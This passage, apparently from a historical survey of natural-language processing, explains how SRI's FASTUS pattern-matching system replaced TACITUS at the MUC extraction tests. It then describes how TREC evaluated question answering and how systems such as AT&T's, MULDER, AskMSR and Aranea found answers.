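| 2. Basic phrases | Groups words around a noun or a verb | "a local concern"; "a Japanese trading house" |
| 3. Complex phrases | Joins phrases where grammar alone is a reliable guide | "The joint venture, Bridgestone Sports Taiwan Co." |
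| 4. Event patterns | Matches phrases to patterns written for the subject | COMPANY sets up JOINT VENTURE with COMPANY |
| 5. Merging | Combines partial records from the whole article | One record of the joint venture, one of its activity |

The early stages of FASTUS left the hardest grammatical decisions open. To parse a sentence fully, a program must decide which word each prepositional phrase modifies, and the SRI group argued that this often requires knowledge of the world. FASTUS recognized only the phrases it could identify reliably. At the pattern stage, it ignored any words outside those phrases and could skip phrases it did not need.

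Much of the system's work was matching different wordings of the same thing. It treated "formed", "announced it was forming" and "signed an agreement forming" as the same verb, so one pattern covered them all. Later versions could also start from a simple pattern such as "GM manufactures cars" and generate variants, including "cars manufactured by GM" and "GM is a car manufacturer".

### What merging could infer

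After the fourth stage, FASTUS has three partial records of production. One contains "golf clubs", another "iron and 'metal wood' clubs", and the third the new company and the starting date. The program merges records if they are compatible, taking into account their closeness in the text and the article's wording. Here it combines all three into a single activity, in which Bridgestone Sports Taiwan Co. will produce iron and "metal wood" clubs from January 1990.

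FASTUS then connects this activity to the joint venture. A joint venture implies some business activity, and the article mentions one. Nothing rules out that the two activities are the same, so the program assumes they are. Hobbs and colleagues call this "inferential coreference". It counts as inference in the sense used here because the program combines several sentences and adds background knowledge. TACITUS did something similar when it took the two explosions to be one, so FASTUS kept a small part of abductive inference, though without using axioms or comparing costs.

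This method can wrongly merge records of different events if the records are compatible. The San Salvador article about the murdered attorney general also reports a guerrilla attack on the home of Vice President-elect Francisco Merino five days earlier. FASTUS created a record of an attack with one uninjured victim from the statement that the attorney general's driver "escaped unscathed". It then merged this record with the attack on Merino's home and identified Merino as the driver. The program had information that a driver and a vice president-elect cannot be the same person, but Merino's title was in a separate table that the merging step did not use.

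Hobbs and colleagues found that 11 of the 13 merges in this article were valid. They also added a rule against merging records that named different victims, which raised recall by about one point. The rule kept the bombing of the attorney general's car separate from the attack on Merino's home, but it did not work for the driver, whom the article does not name.

Merging also depends on what the patterns find. FASTUS did not record the attorney general's two bodyguards as victims because it had no pattern for one person "traveling with" another. Merging also could not derive an explosion from "hitting a dynamite charge" unless a developer had written a pattern for that wording. While it was still defending TACITUS, the SRI group acknowledged that simple shortcuts could recover some of the information in the train article, but it expected them to be less accurate.

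### Three and a half weeks in May 1992

During development, SRI tested FASTUS on the 100 articles from the MUC-3 test, which it had set aside for this purpose. We can therefore compare the two programs on the same texts, although the template had changed somewhat in between.

| Date | Program | Test articles | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1991 | TACITUS | MUC-3 test | 25% | 48% |
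| 6 May 1992 | FASTUS | MUC-3 test | 8% | 42% |
| 1 June 1992 | FASTUS | MUC-3 test | 44% | 57% |
| MUC-4, 1992 | FASTUS | MUC-4 test, same period as training | 44% | 55% |
| MUC-4, 1992 | FASTUS | MUC-4 test, different period | 44% | 52% |

A later SRI paper gives TACITUS 24% recall and 40% precision on this task. FASTUS is well ahead with either set of figures.

FASTUS took about 12 minutes to process 100 articles, so its developers could change a pattern, run the program on hundreds of practice articles and see the effect the same day. In May 1992, even a few hours of work noticeably improved the score. TACITUS's developers had used only the first 100 of the 1,300 practice articles to work on its grammar and axioms, partly because the others had no reliable answer key.

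The result took more than the three and a half weeks of work between 6 May and 1 June. SRI had spent about four months designing and building FASTUS before the first test on 6 May. FASTUS also used the TACITUS dictionary, and the group already knew the terrorism task from the year before.

### Massachusetts, General Electric and the move to patterns

FASTUS was inspired partly by CIRCUS, a fairly simple system from the University of Massachusetts that had done well at MUC-3. The SRI group saw that CIRCUS did much less analysis than the systems from SRI, General Electric and New York University. Hobbs and colleagues write that the Massachusetts group was "not doing a lot of processing" but was doing the "right" processing for the task.

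The best system at MUC-4, from General Electric, had about the same precision as FASTUS but higher recall, at 62% against 44%. It is hard to say whether deeper analysis explains the difference. Hobbs and colleagues counted the General Electric system among the deep ones in 1991, but they also cited the company's group for giving grammar a smaller role. They stressed that the system had been in development for more than five years, and believed that FASTUS could reach similar scores with another month or two of work.

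The MUC-5 results did not support this, although the test was imperfect because the subject changed to joint ventures. In English, FASTUS had 34% recall and 56% precision, for an F-score of about 43, while the best system scored about 53. FASTUS beat every system outside the Tipster program, but two of the four Tipster groups, which had funding and several extra months, scored higher.

Other groups also moved to patterns. New York University had started from a full parse at every earlier MUC, but it switched to finite-state patterns for MUC-6 in 1995 and gave its paper the alternative title *Where's the Syntax?* The University of Sheffield's MUC-6 system, however, still parsed sentences and built a model of the whole text.

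MUC-6 gave teams one month to prepare, which favoured pattern matching. The stages of a pattern matcher that recognize phrases hardly change from one domain to the next, and a developer can write and test new event patterns quickly. TACITUS could reuse its grammar, but only about 20 of its core axioms had carried over from naval messages to terrorism.

### Was inference unnecessary or too slow?

One explanation for the change is that the task did not require much inference. SRI's researchers leaned towards this view after MUC-4, concluding that extraction was "much easier than anyone ever thought" because a program could fill the templates while ignoring most of the difficulties of the text. *Description of the JV-FASTUS System Used for MUC-5* (Appelt, Hobbs and colleagues, 1993) likewise calls extraction "much simpler and more tractable" than understanding a text. The results partly support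 this view, since FASTUS had far higher recall than TACITUS without losing precision. On this task, a system gained more by matching a wider range of wordings than by reasoning about a narrower one.

But FASTUS still missed more than half of the answers. The SRI group's error analysis of the San Salvador article gives some idea of why. Two missing patterns caused nine errors, and two bad merges caused seven. Adding patterns would fix the first kind of error, but the bad merges are harder to fix that way because the program had found the facts and attached them to the wrong event. The analysis covered only this article, which the organizers had selected for its many difficulties, and the group did not know whether the errors were typical.

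The other explanation is that inference could have helped but was too slow to develop in the time allowed. The group's MUC-3 paper gives the limiting factor as "Time." The error counts for TACITUS support this explanation. Missing axioms, simple and complex, caused 63 mistakes, more than twice as many as proofs that ran out of time. The program's slowness seems to have hurt its results mostly indirectly, by limiting how much knowledge the developers could add and test.

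Yet adding axioms might have made the program slower still. TACITUS could prove each item in the logical form, assume it or identify it with an earlier assumption, so the number of possible combinations grew exponentially. The group warned that new axioms could interact with old ones until the program could no longer find an interpretation even when it had all the necessary knowledge. Six years of work on TACITUS had not solved this problem, although only a small part of that time went into the terrorism task.

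The evidence favours development time as the explanation, but the simplicity of the task made the delay a greater disadvantage. When many slots depend on common wordings, an hour spent on patterns improves results quickly, while an axiom about flags at bomb sites may affect only one article.

A direct test would have been to run TACITUS on the output of FASTUS, so that TACITUS reasoned only about relevant, already simplified text. SRI originally planned to do this, but in mid-May 1992, about two weeks before the official test, the group decided that FASTUS was doing well enough to be the complete system.

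In their first full report on FASTUS, its developers warned that the linguistic problems they had bypassed "are still out there". They thought competitive evaluations lead everyone to work on the easiest problems first, and that researchers would have to return to the hard ones, both to handle more complex tasks and to do better on simple ones. In 1995 the best system at MUC-6 had 47% recall on event templates, close to the 44% FASTUS had reached three years earlier, though on a new subject and after only a month of preparation.

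## How did TREC test question answering, and how did systems score?

TREC's first question-answering task, in 1999, was lenient. For each question, a system returned up to five short strings, ranked from best to worst, and earned credit if any of them contained the answer. NIST made the task stricter in most of the following years, so scores from 1999 and 2007 measure quite different things.

### From five strings to one exact answer

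In 1999, one version of the task allowed answer strings of up to 250 bytes and the other allowed up to 50 (one byte holds one English letter). NIST reports that fairly simple programs that treated a text as an unordered collection of words did well enough at 250 bytes, about the length of a short paragraph. Voorhees and Tice (2000) found that programs needed some explicit analysis of language to do well at 50 bytes.

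Assessors could accept even a short string when the system had not worked out which part of it was the answer. Voorhees's *Evaluating the Evaluation* lists strings they accepted for a 2001 question, "What river in the US is known as the Big Muddy?" The best was "the Mississippi". Another was "Known as Big Muddy, the Mississippi is the longest", which is exactly 50 characters. A third was "Known; Mississippi; US,; Minnesota;Gulf Mexico", in which the system had not singled out any one term as the answer. From 2002, NIST therefore accepted only one answer per question, and it had to be exact.

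| Year | Main change to the task |
|---|---|
| 1999 | Up to five strings per question |
| 2000 | Questions from real users |
| 2001 | Some questions have no answer in the collection; a separate task asks for lists |
| 2002 | One exact answer per question, with the questions ordered by the system's confidence |
| 2003 | Factoid, list and definition questions in one test |
| 2004 | Questions grouped in series about one person, organization or thing |
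| 2005 | Events as subjects; more questions that refer back to earlier answers |
| 2006 | The answer must be the most recent one in the collection |
| 2007 | Blogs as well as newswire |

A list question asks for every instance of something, such as the names of chewing gums. A definition question, such as "Who is Vlad the Impaler?", asks for whatever is interesting about its subject. The 2004 series combined all the types. The series on Franz Kafka asked where and when he was born, what his ethnic background was and what books he wrote. Like every series, it ended with a question labelled "Other", which meant "tell me other interesting things about this target". Systems had to answer the questions in order and could use earlier questions and answers, but could not look ahead.

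The series came close to testing multi-step questions, in which one answer depends on another. A 2005 series on Shiite Muslims asked "Who was the first Imam of the Shiite sect of Islam?" and then "Where is his tomb?" A system had to identify the imam before it could look for his tomb, but NIST had already split the problem into steps and ordered them, so the system did not have to work out that it needed the imam's name first.

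### Where the questions came from

The people who prepared the 1999 test wrote its questions themselves. In 2000 NIST switched to questions that real users had asked, which it said made the task considerably harder. The 2001 questions came from the logs of two search engines, MSNSearch and AskJeeves, according to NIST's *TREC 2001 QA Data* (2002). The same two search engines supplied the 2002 questions, and NIST corrected the spelling and grammar without changing the content. The factoid and definition questions for 2003 came from Microsoft and AOL logs, according to NIST's *TREC 2003 QA Data*. Assessors wrote the list questions.

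Assessors took over most of the question writing when TREC began using series. Voorhees explains in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* that NIST staff picked the subjects from search logs, and an assessor wrote down what he or she would want to know about each one, usually before searching the documents. Many of these questions were unusable because the collection did not contain the answers or because the answers to a list question were not names, so NIST edited the series heavily.

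Voorhees and Dang report in *Overview of the TREC 2005 Question Answering Track* that the assessors searched the documents first, then wrote questions whose answers they had found, trying to phrase them as if they had not yet seen the documents. Because every series needed a list question with names as answers, assessors sometimes asked one that did not interest them. Searching first avoided wasted questions, but it also favoured questions whose answers a journalist had already written down, because an assessor would have had to drop any question whose answer no article stated.

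### What counted as a right answer

From 2002, assessors gave each response to a factoid question one of four judgments. The table shows an example of each for the Big Muddy question. The examples for "wrong" and "not supported" are invented.

| Judgment | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "the Ohio" | It is the wrong river |
| Not supported | "the Mississippi", citing an article on barge traffic | The article does not mention the nickname |
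| Not exact | "Known as Big Muddy, the Mississippi is the longest" | It contains more than the answer |
| Right | "the Mississippi", citing an article that gives the nickname | The answer is exact and the article supports it |

An exact answer did not have to be the shortest possible one. NIST told the assessors to accept "Mississippi river" for a question that asked for a river, even though the word "river" was redundant.

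Only the last judgment earned credit, so a system had to give a correct answer and cite one document that supported it. A true answer from the web earned no credit if the system could not find a supporting article in the collection. Under NIST's *TREC 2006 Question Answering Track Guidelines*, if a system gave the true answer but nobody found a document that supported it, the official answer was still NIL, the response for a question that the collection could not answer.

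A factoid response could cite only one document, so a system that combined facts from two articles would earn credit only if one of them supported the answer by itself. In a list, each item had its own supporting document, and systems could find each item separately. List questions therefore tested whether a system could collect facts from several documents, which is easier than drawing a conclusion from them jointly.

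Until 2005, the cited document also determined the period a question referred to. "Ronald Reagan" was a right answer to "Who is the President of the United States?" if the document dated from 1987, even when later articles in the collection named George Bush or Bill Clinton. This rule no longer made sense once a series of questions could be about an event. In a series about France's victory in the 1998 World Cup, the French coach had to be Aimé Jacquet, not whoever held the job in another year.

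*Overview of the TREC 2006 Question Answering Track* (Dang, Lin and Kelly) distinguishes locally correct answers from globally correct ones. An answer was locally correct if the cited document supported it but a more recent document contradicted it. It was globally correct if the cited document supported it and no later document contradicted it. Only globally correct answers counted. In 2007 assessors could also consider how many sources supported an answer and how credible they were. Systems still cited one document, but to choose well they now had to compare it with others. Assessors still judged answers against the document collection, so a globally correct answer could be false.

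### How often assessors disagreed

In 2002, three assessors independently judged all 15,948 different responses and disagreed on 1,886 of them, or about 12%. That rate understates how hard the judging was, because most responses were obviously wrong. Among the 3,725 responses that at least one assessor considered something other than wrong, the assessors disagreed about half the time.

A third of the disagreements were about whether a response was right or inexact. When the question was whom Tom Cruise was married to, some assessors accepted "Kidman" and others wanted "Nicole Kidman". Some rejected "actress Nicole Kidman" because it contained too much. They also differed on whether a date one day off was wrong or inexact, though neither judgment earned credit.

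To find out how much this mattered, Voorhees ranked the systems by the judgments of one assessor per question and compared the result with the official ranking. She used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average tau was 0.945 when she ranked systems by the number of right answers and 0.930 when she used the official score for 2002, which also depended on confidence. Pairs of systems changed places 177 times under the official score, but never when their scores differed by 0.07 or more. The choice of assessor therefore hardly affects the comparison between a strong system and a weak one, but it can reverse the order of two systems with similar scores.

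### Measures for factoid and list questions

From 1999 to 2001, the score for a question was the reciprocal of the rank of the first correct string, or 0 if no string was correct. A system's overall score, its mean reciprocal rank, was the average over all questions. For example, a system whose first correct strings were in first, second and fourth place on three questions, and which had none on a fourth, would score (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 0) / 4, or about 0.44, although it found an answer to three of the four questions.

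In 2002 systems gave one answer per question and put the questions in order, from the answer they were most confident in to the one they were least confident in. For *Q* questions, the confidence-weighted score is

$$\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q}\frac{\text{number of right answers among the first } i}{i}$$

A system that answers two out of three questions correctly scores (1/1 + 2/2 + 2/3) / 3, or 0.89, if it puts the wrong answer last. With the same answers, it scores (0/1 + 1/2 + 2/3) / 3, or 0.39, if it puts the wrong one first. Because order affected the score, a system with 54.2% of its answers right finished ahead of one with 58.0% in the 2002 ranking.

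In later years the score for factoid questions was simply accuracy, the share of questions with a right answer.

TREC scored list questions by F-score, weighting recall and precision equally. Suppose the assessors know of eight museums that have displayed Chanel clothing. A system returns ten items, of which five are right, but two of those are the same museum under different names, so it has four distinct right answers. Precision is 4/10, recall is 4/8, and F is 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.9, or 44%. If the system had left out the duplicate, it would have scored 47%.

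The list of known answers combined every correct answer returned by any system with those the assessors had found while writing the question. In 2007 the median question had 7 known answers, and one had 64.

### Nuggets

Definition and "Other" questions, such as a request for interesting things about Kafka, have no single right answer. An assessor therefore read all the systems' responses and drew up a list of nuggets. A nugget is one atomic fact, such as that Kafka worked for an insurance company. The assessor decided yes or no whether each response contained it, even if the wording differed. Some nuggets were marked "vital", meaning a good response had to include them. The others were "okay", meaning they were welcome but not required.

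Recall was the share of vital nuggets that the response contained. Precision was harder to define, because nobody can count all the facts in a piece of text. NIST used length instead. A response could use 100 characters, not counting spaces, for each nugget it contained, whether vital or okay. If it was longer than this allowance, precision was

$$1 - \frac{\text{length} - \text{allowance}}{\text{length}}$$

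Suppose a subject has four vital nuggets, and a 500-character response contains two of them and one okay nugget. Recall is 2/4. The allowance is 300 characters, so precision is 1 − 200/500, or 0.6. With TREC's weight of 3, the F-score is 51%. If the system adds another 500 characters with nothing of interest, precision halves to 0.3, but the F-score falls only to 47%. If the extra text contains one more vital nugget, the score rises to 69%. A system that was unsure what was important could therefore gain by including more.

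The scores depended heavily on one assessor's idea of what was interesting. For the 2005 test, someone at the University of Maryland wrote down what he considered good nuggets for each subject. His F-score was only 30%, against 25% for the best system. Voorhees and Dang caution that this is not an upper limit for systems, because he sometimes repeated information from earlier questions and wrote shorter responses than the best systems did. Even so, if a careful person scores only 30%, the test is a poor measure of how far systems were from human ability.

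The division into vital and okay nuggets also caused a problem when a subject had only one or two vital nuggets, because a response that missed them scored zero no matter how many other facts it contained. The nugget pyramid method addressed this. NIST collected nine sets of judgments from eight assessors on which nuggets were vital, and weighted each nugget according to how many sets marked it as vital. Recall became the weight of the nuggets found divided by the total weight of all nuggets.

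Dang and colleagues compared pyramid scoring with scoring by a single assessor on the 2006 responses. Average scores for whole systems were almost perfectly correlated, at 0.987. For single questions the correlation was 0.870, and in 16.4% of cases a response received some credit under pyramid scoring but none from the single assessor. Pyramid scoring became the official method in 2007.

TREC returned to nuggets in 2024, in a track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes an answer from documents that a search program has found. Language models can now also do the assessors' work. A model builds a list of nuggets for a question over repeated calls, then uses one prompt to label them as vital or okay and another to decide which of them an answer contains. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) checked this procedure against human assessors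 on the 2024 answers. The fully automatic scores ranked systems much as the human ones did, and agreement was higher still when people produced the nuggets and the model only matched them. Agreement on individual questions was weaker. As with the pyramid, averaging over many questions removes much of this disagreement, so the automatic scores are better suited to comparing systems than to finding out why one failed on a particular question.

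### Results by year

In 1999 the most accurate systems found an answer to more than two thirds of the questions. In 2000 the best system, Falcon from Southern Methodist University, answered about 65%, and the next best about 42%. Falcon combined several kinds of language processing with abductive reasoning, which SRI had given up at MUC. We cannot tell from the score alone how much the reasoning contributed.

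In 2002 the best system, from the Language Computer Corporation, answered 415 of 500 questions correctly. The table shows the share of factoid questions that the four most accurate groups answered correctly in that year and in three later years.

| Year | Factoid questions | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 500 | 83.0% | 58.0% | 54.2% | 38.4% |
| 2004 | 230 | 77.0% | 64.3% | 62.6% | 34.3% |
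| 2005 | 362 | 71.3% | 66.6% | 32.6% | 30.9% |
| 2007 | 360 | 70.6% | 49.4% | 28.9% | 25.8% |

Two or three groups were far ahead of everyone else each year. In 2002 the systems ranked fourth to fourteenth scored between 38.4% and 24.8%, and the tenth-best group in each of the other three years scored about 21%. Most systems at MUC-6 had been close together. A statement about the best TREC systems may therefore be far from true of a typical one. In 2004, at least half of the submitted runs failed on each of 212 of the 230 factoid questions.

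Yet few questions were beyond every system. In 2007 the collection had a known answer to 344 factoid questions, and for 318 of them at least one run gave the right answer. In 2005 the figure was 327 out of 345. Some of these successes were probably luck, since groups submitted 51 runs in 2007 and 71 in 2005, but for most questions at least one program could find the answer in the text.

Scores on list questions were lower. The best F-score was 62% in 2004, 47% in 2005 and 48% in 2007, and the third-best group scored 26%, 13% and 15% in those years. These low scores are only weak evidence that systems could not combine documents, since most groups ran their factoid system and returned more of its answers. According to Voorhees, the main difficulty was deciding how many answers to return.

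The best scores on "Other" questions were 46% in 2004, 25% in 2005 and 33% in 2007, and different groups led. The Language Computer Corporation ranked first on factoids in 2004 but eighth on these, so being good at finding a specific fact did not necessarily make a system good at choosing which facts to report.

The 2004 results also give some indication of how well systems handled context. The first question in a series usually named its subject in full, while later ones could use "he" or "the band". IBM's system answered 44% of first questions and 27% of later ones, and MIT's fell from 47% to 26%. The leading system fell less, from 84% to 74%. Missing context may not fully explain the drops, because later questions could also be harder in other ways, and there were only 62 first questions. The test was also mild, since most of the pronouns referred to the subject of the series, whose name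 NIST supplied.

### Why the years are not comparable

The best factoid score fell from 83.0% in 2002 to 70.6% in 2007, but this does not mean the technology got worse. The tasks in any two years of TREC differed too much for a fair comparison, unlike those in MUC-3 and MUC-4.

In 1999 and 2000, a question counted as answered if any of a system's five strings was right. From 2002, a system had one attempt and had to mark the exact answer. A two-thirds score in 1999 is therefore a much weaker result than the same score in 2005. The questions also became harder between 1999 and 2000, though the format hardly changed, so NIST considered Falcon's 65% in 2000 a very significant improvement over the slightly higher best score of 1999.

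The 2005 test was meant to be nearly the same as the 2004 test, but scores were noticeably lower. Voorhees and Dang attribute this to the new event subjects and to the larger number of questions that referred back to earlier answers. Events are harder to look up because they usually have no fixed name. The leader lost almost six points on factoid questions, but the National University of Singapore's score rose from 62.6% to 66.6%.

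The best scores rose in 2007 after several years of general decline, although the organizers had expected blogs to make the task harder because they are less well written and less reliable than newswire. Blogs had less influence than planned, since only 15% of the factoid questions had an answer that was in the blogs but not in the newswire. Assessors also trusted news articles more, and when a blog and a newspaper disagreed, they treated the newspaper's answer as globally correct. The 2007 scores are therefore weak evidence of how well systems could read blogs.

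### Questions without an answer

From 2001, a system could respond NIL to say that the collection held no answer. NIL was the right response to 46 of the 500 questions in 2002, 22 of the 230 factoid questions in 2004 and 16 of the 360 in 2007. NIST calculated precision and recall separately for NIL responses.

Most systems did badly at recognizing unanswerable questions. The best one in 2004 responded NIL 14 times and was right 12 times, but it missed 10 of the 22 unanswerable questions. The University of Wales, Bangor, identified 19 of the 22 but responded NIL 77 times.

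By 2007 systems were still little better than chance at identifying unanswerable questions, for which the correct response was NIL. A system that responded NIL to every question would have had a precision of 4.4%. The University of Lethbridge's system identified 8 of the 16 unanswerable questions, but its precision was 5.2%, so it responded NIL about 150 times. The highest precision among the ten best groups was 9.1%, from a system that responded NIL 11 times and was right once. The two most accurate systems overall never gave a correct NIL.

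Answering NIL correctly is difficult partly because no passage states that the collection lacks an answer. A system has to infer this from a failed search, and the search may have failed only because an article used different words from the question. Voorhees notes that many systems in 2002 responded NIL when they could not find an answer, rather than when they had good evidence that there was none.

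The scoring also gave groups little reason to work on the problem. Voorhees argued that in many applications a wrong answer is much worse than "don't know", but the accuracy measure used in later years gave zero for both a wrong answer and a wrong NIL. With only 16 unanswerable questions out of 360, a system that never responded NIL could lose at most 4.4 percentage points, and a doubtful guess was often more likely to score than NIL.

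## How did a TREC system find an answer?

Most TREC systems answered a factoid question by looking for a name or number of the right kind near words from the question. *Question Answering Using a Large NLP System*, which describes a Microsoft program, gives the sample question "Who invented the paper clip?" This method suits that question well because it asks for a person, and an article with the answer would probably use the same words.

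### From the question to a name

AT&T entered a typical system in 1999, which Abney, Collins and Singhal describe in *Answer Extraction*. For the paper-clip question, such a system goes through six steps:

1. It predicts the answer type, the kind of thing the question asks for. "Who" means a person, "where" a location, "when" a date and "how many" a quantity. For "what" and "which", the program looks up the noun that follows, so "What company...?" asks for an organization.
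2. It turns the question into search terms. Words like "who" and "the" are too common to help, which leaves "invented", "paper" and "clip".
3. It retrieves documents that contain these terms and selects the most promising passages. AT&T's program kept 50.
4. It marks the named entities in the passages.
5. It keeps the entities of the predicted type, in this case people.
6. It ranks them and returns the best one, or the best five under the rules of 1999.

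To choose passages, AT&T's program first scored each sentence by adding up the weights of the search terms in it. Rare words had higher weights than common ones, and a pair of words that occurred together in both the question and the sentence, such as "paper clip", earned a bonus. A passage was a sentence with its two neighbours, and its score was

$$\frac{1}{4}S_{i-1} + \frac{1}{2}S_i + \frac{1}{4}S_{i+1}$$

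where $S_i$ is the score of the middle sentence.

Neighbouring sentences matter if an article reads "Edvin Halvorsen worked in Oslo. He invented the paper clip in 1899." (Halvorsen is fictional, like everyone else in the paper-clip examples.) The second sentence has all the search terms but no name. Halvorsen is a candidate because the passage also includes the first sentence. The program gets the same answer as a human reader because the name is nearby, without having to recognize that "he" is Halvorsen, as the reader would.

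The table shows how the method handles three made-up sentences, each treated as a whole passage for simplicity. The weights, also made up, are 2 for "invented", 1 for "paper", 3 for "clip" and a bonus of 2 for "paper clip".

| Illustrative sentence | Score | Named entities | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Edvin Halvorsen invented the paper clip in Oslo in 1899." | 8 | Edvin Halvorsen, Oslo, 1899 | Edvin Halvorsen |
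| "Clara Whitlock, who invented the stapler, never used a paper clip." | 8 | Clara Whitlock | Clara Whitlock |
| "Halvorsen bent a wire into a clip for loose documents." | 3 | Halvorsen | Halvorsen |

The first two sentences have the same word overlap with the question. Some systems would break the tie by how close each name is to the search terms. Halvorsen's name is one, three and four words away, and Whitlock's is two, eight and nine, so they would choose Halvorsen. AT&T's program gave a name 10 points each time it appeared in a top-scoring passage and 1 point each time it appeared in any other. It treated "Edvin Halvorsen" and "Halvorsen" as one person because they end in the same word, so Halvorsen would get 11 points and Whitlock 10.

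If the collection did not contain the first sentence, Whitlock would still have 10 points and Halvorsen 1, so the program would answer that Clara Whitlock invented the paper clip. Her sentence contains a person and all the right words, and the program never checks who invented what. Abney and colleagues mention ignoring the words around a name as one cause of their ranking errors.

*TREC2002 QA at BBN* (Xu, Licuanan and colleagues, 2002) describes a grammatical check that the research company BBN added to its system. For a question like "Who killed X?", the program ranked a candidate higher if it was the subject of "killed" in a sentence where X was the object. On practice questions, answers that passed this check were right 49% of the time, compared with 23% for the rest. But together with two simpler checks, it raised the share of right answers by only two percentage points.

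The paper-clip example suggests one reason the gain might be small. Whitlock fails the check because the object of "invented" in her sentence is the stapler, but Halvorsen fails too, because the only remaining sentence about him doesn't contain "invented". The check therefore leaves the order unchanged, with Whitlock still ranked first. To choose Halvorsen, the program would need the information that bending a wire into a clip for documents can amount to inventing the paper clip.

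### Search from retrieval, names from MUC

The sequence joins two older technologies. The search terms, their weights and the ranking of passages came from information retrieval, and name recognition came from MUC-style extraction. AT&T searched with a modified version of SMART, an established document-retrieval system. BBN combined its own search engine with IdentiFinder, its program for recognizing named entities. The University of Sheffield, which had also taken part in MUC-6, connected other groups' search engines to its existing extraction system, according to NIST's *Proceedings* (1999).

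Named entities were a natural choice because programs came closer to human accuracy on them than on any other part of MUC, and because the answer to most factoid questions is a person, place, date or number. These four types covered 67% of the 1999 questions. AT&T's system had a correct answer among its first five for 60% of these questions but for only 15% of the others. The others included questions about amounts of money, which the program did not yet handle, and questions such as "Why did David Koresh ask the FBI for a word processor?", whose answer is not a named entity.

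Abney and colleagues also traced the errors in a sample of 50 questions. The system failed on 22% because it could not handle the type of answer required, and on another 16% because the retrieved passages did not contain the answer. Mistakes in recognizing, classifying and ranking accounted for another 14%. So in most of the failures, the right answer was never among the system's candidates.

Other groups varied the sequence. IBM labeled about 20 classes of entity throughout the collection in advance and included the labels in its search index, so its search program could look directly for passages that contained both "paper clip" and a person label. Cymfony, a company whose system also built on information extraction, concluded that recognizing named entities was often necessary for most types of question. It expected a breakthrough from extracting relationships and events, the part of MUC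 on which systems had done much worse.

Systems still made errors even in predicting the type of answer. Hofmann, Jijkoun and colleagues (2007) report in *The University of Amsterdam at the TREC 2007 QA Track* that their system gave answers like "1792" to "Who is Mozart?" An extra type check raised its accuracy on factoid questions from 7.2% to 8.3%, so wrong types caused only a small share of its errors.

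### Why 250 bytes were easier than 50

AT&T's entries in the 1999 task show how much harder the 50-byte version was for programs that relied on word overlap. Without steps for named entities, AT&T had a correct answer among its five strings for 68% of the questions when it submitted passages trimmed to 250 bytes, but for only 38.9% when it submitted single sentences trimmed to 50 bytes. The full system, which used similar retrieval methods and added the named-entity steps, reached 46% with answers that averaged only 10.5 bytes.

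According to NIST's *Question Answering Techniques*, systems producing 50-byte answers usually looked first for a nearby entity of the right type and fell back on retrieval techniques if that failed.

A 250-byte string has room for both Halvorsen and Whitlock, and a reader can see which of them invented the paper clip. When the answer must be short, the program has to choose between them. Recognizing names narrows the choice but does not establish how a person is connected to the paper clip.

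### Asking the web first

Suppose the TREC collection contains only the sentences about Whitlock's stapler and Halvorsen's wire. The web is much larger, so it is more likely to have a page with the words "Edvin Halvorsen invented the paper clip". Several groups therefore searched the web for the answer.

MULDER, from the University of Washington, was one of the first such systems. Kwok, Etzioni and Weld wrote in *Scaling Question Answering to the Web* (2001) that they believed it was the first general-purpose, fully automated question-answering system on the web. For "Who was the first American in space?", it could search Google for the exact phrase "The first American in space was". This search found 34 pages, and on most of them the phrase was followed by some version of Alan Shepard's name. MULDER sent about four queries per question, ranging from exact phrases to loose keywords, which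 it included in case the exact phrases found nothing.

MULDER still relied on grammar, parsing both the question and the extracts from web pages. It collected noun phrases, numbers or dates as candidate answers and scored them by their closeness to important search terms. It then grouped similar candidates and added their scores. In the developers' example, "Alan B. Shepard" scores 2, "Shepard" 1 and "John Glenn" 2, so Shepard wins with a total of 3. Grouping doubled the share of questions whose first answer was right, from 17% to 34%.

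Microsoft's AskMSR used little grammatical analysis. Brill, Lin and colleagues (2001) explain in *Data-Intensive Question Answering* that it turned questions into the beginnings of statements by moving words around. For "What is relative humidity?", it tried "is" in every position, which produced both "relative humidity is" and the useless "relative is humidity". The useless versions did little harm because they rarely retrieved bad pages. Each rewrite had a weight, such as 5 for an exact phrase and 1 for the separate keywords.

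AskMSR sent the rewrites to Google and used only the short summaries in the search results, up to 100 for each rewrite. It collected every sequence of one to three words, except those containing very common words. For each summary a sequence appeared in, AskMSR added the weight of the rewrite that had returned that summary to the sequence's score. Here is a made-up count for the paper clip, with a weight of 5 for the phrase "invented the paper clip" and 1 for the keywords.

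| Word sequence | Summaries found by phrase | Summaries found by keywords | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halvorsen | 3 | 6 | 3 × 5 + 6 = 21 |
| Edvin Halvorsen | 2 | 4 | 2 × 5 + 4 = 14 |
| office supplies | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Otto Brandt | 1 | 1 | 1 × 5 + 1 = 6 |
| 1899 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Clara Whitlock | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The program then adjusts the totals with about 15 hand-written filters. For a "who" question, the filters give higher totals to sequences that look like names, so "office supplies" and "1899" rank lower. Finally, the program merges overlapping sequences, so "Edvin Halvorsen" replaces "Halvorsen" and keeps the higher total of 21. One page wrongly names Otto Brandt as the inventor, but the other pages give Halvorsen a higher total. Whitlock gains no points from the exact phrase because her sentence has "invented the stapler" instead. Matching the exact phrase therefore has the same effect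 here as BBN's grammatical check, but the program doesn't need to analyse grammar.

AskMSR looked for the supporting document that TREC required by searching the newswire collection for the question's words together with the proposed answer, and it usually cited the first result. Many otherwise correct answers failed at this step, which is called answer projection.

*Question Answering from the Web Using Knowledge Annotation and Knowledge Mining Techniques* (Lin and Katz, 2003) describes MIT's Aranea, which refined the counting. For "When did the Mesozoic period end?", Aranea looked for "the Mesozoic period ended" followed by up to five words. It collected sequences of up to four words as possible answers. It then added the score of a shorter answer to that of any longer one that contained it, so "Edvin Halvorsen" would get 14 + 21 = 35. It also gave more weight to rare words.

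A second part of Aranea looked up answers to common kinds of question in sources that people had already organized. One rule recognized "When was x born?" and took the date from a biography website. The group wrote 28 such rules for seven sources in a few days. At TREC 2002, the rules answered 42 of the 500 questions and got 30 right (71%). The counting method handled the other 458 and got 33% right. Looking up answers in a database was more reliable, but most questions had no suitable database.

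### How well the web systems did

The published results are hard to compare because the rules differed.

| System | Questions | What counted as success | Success rate |
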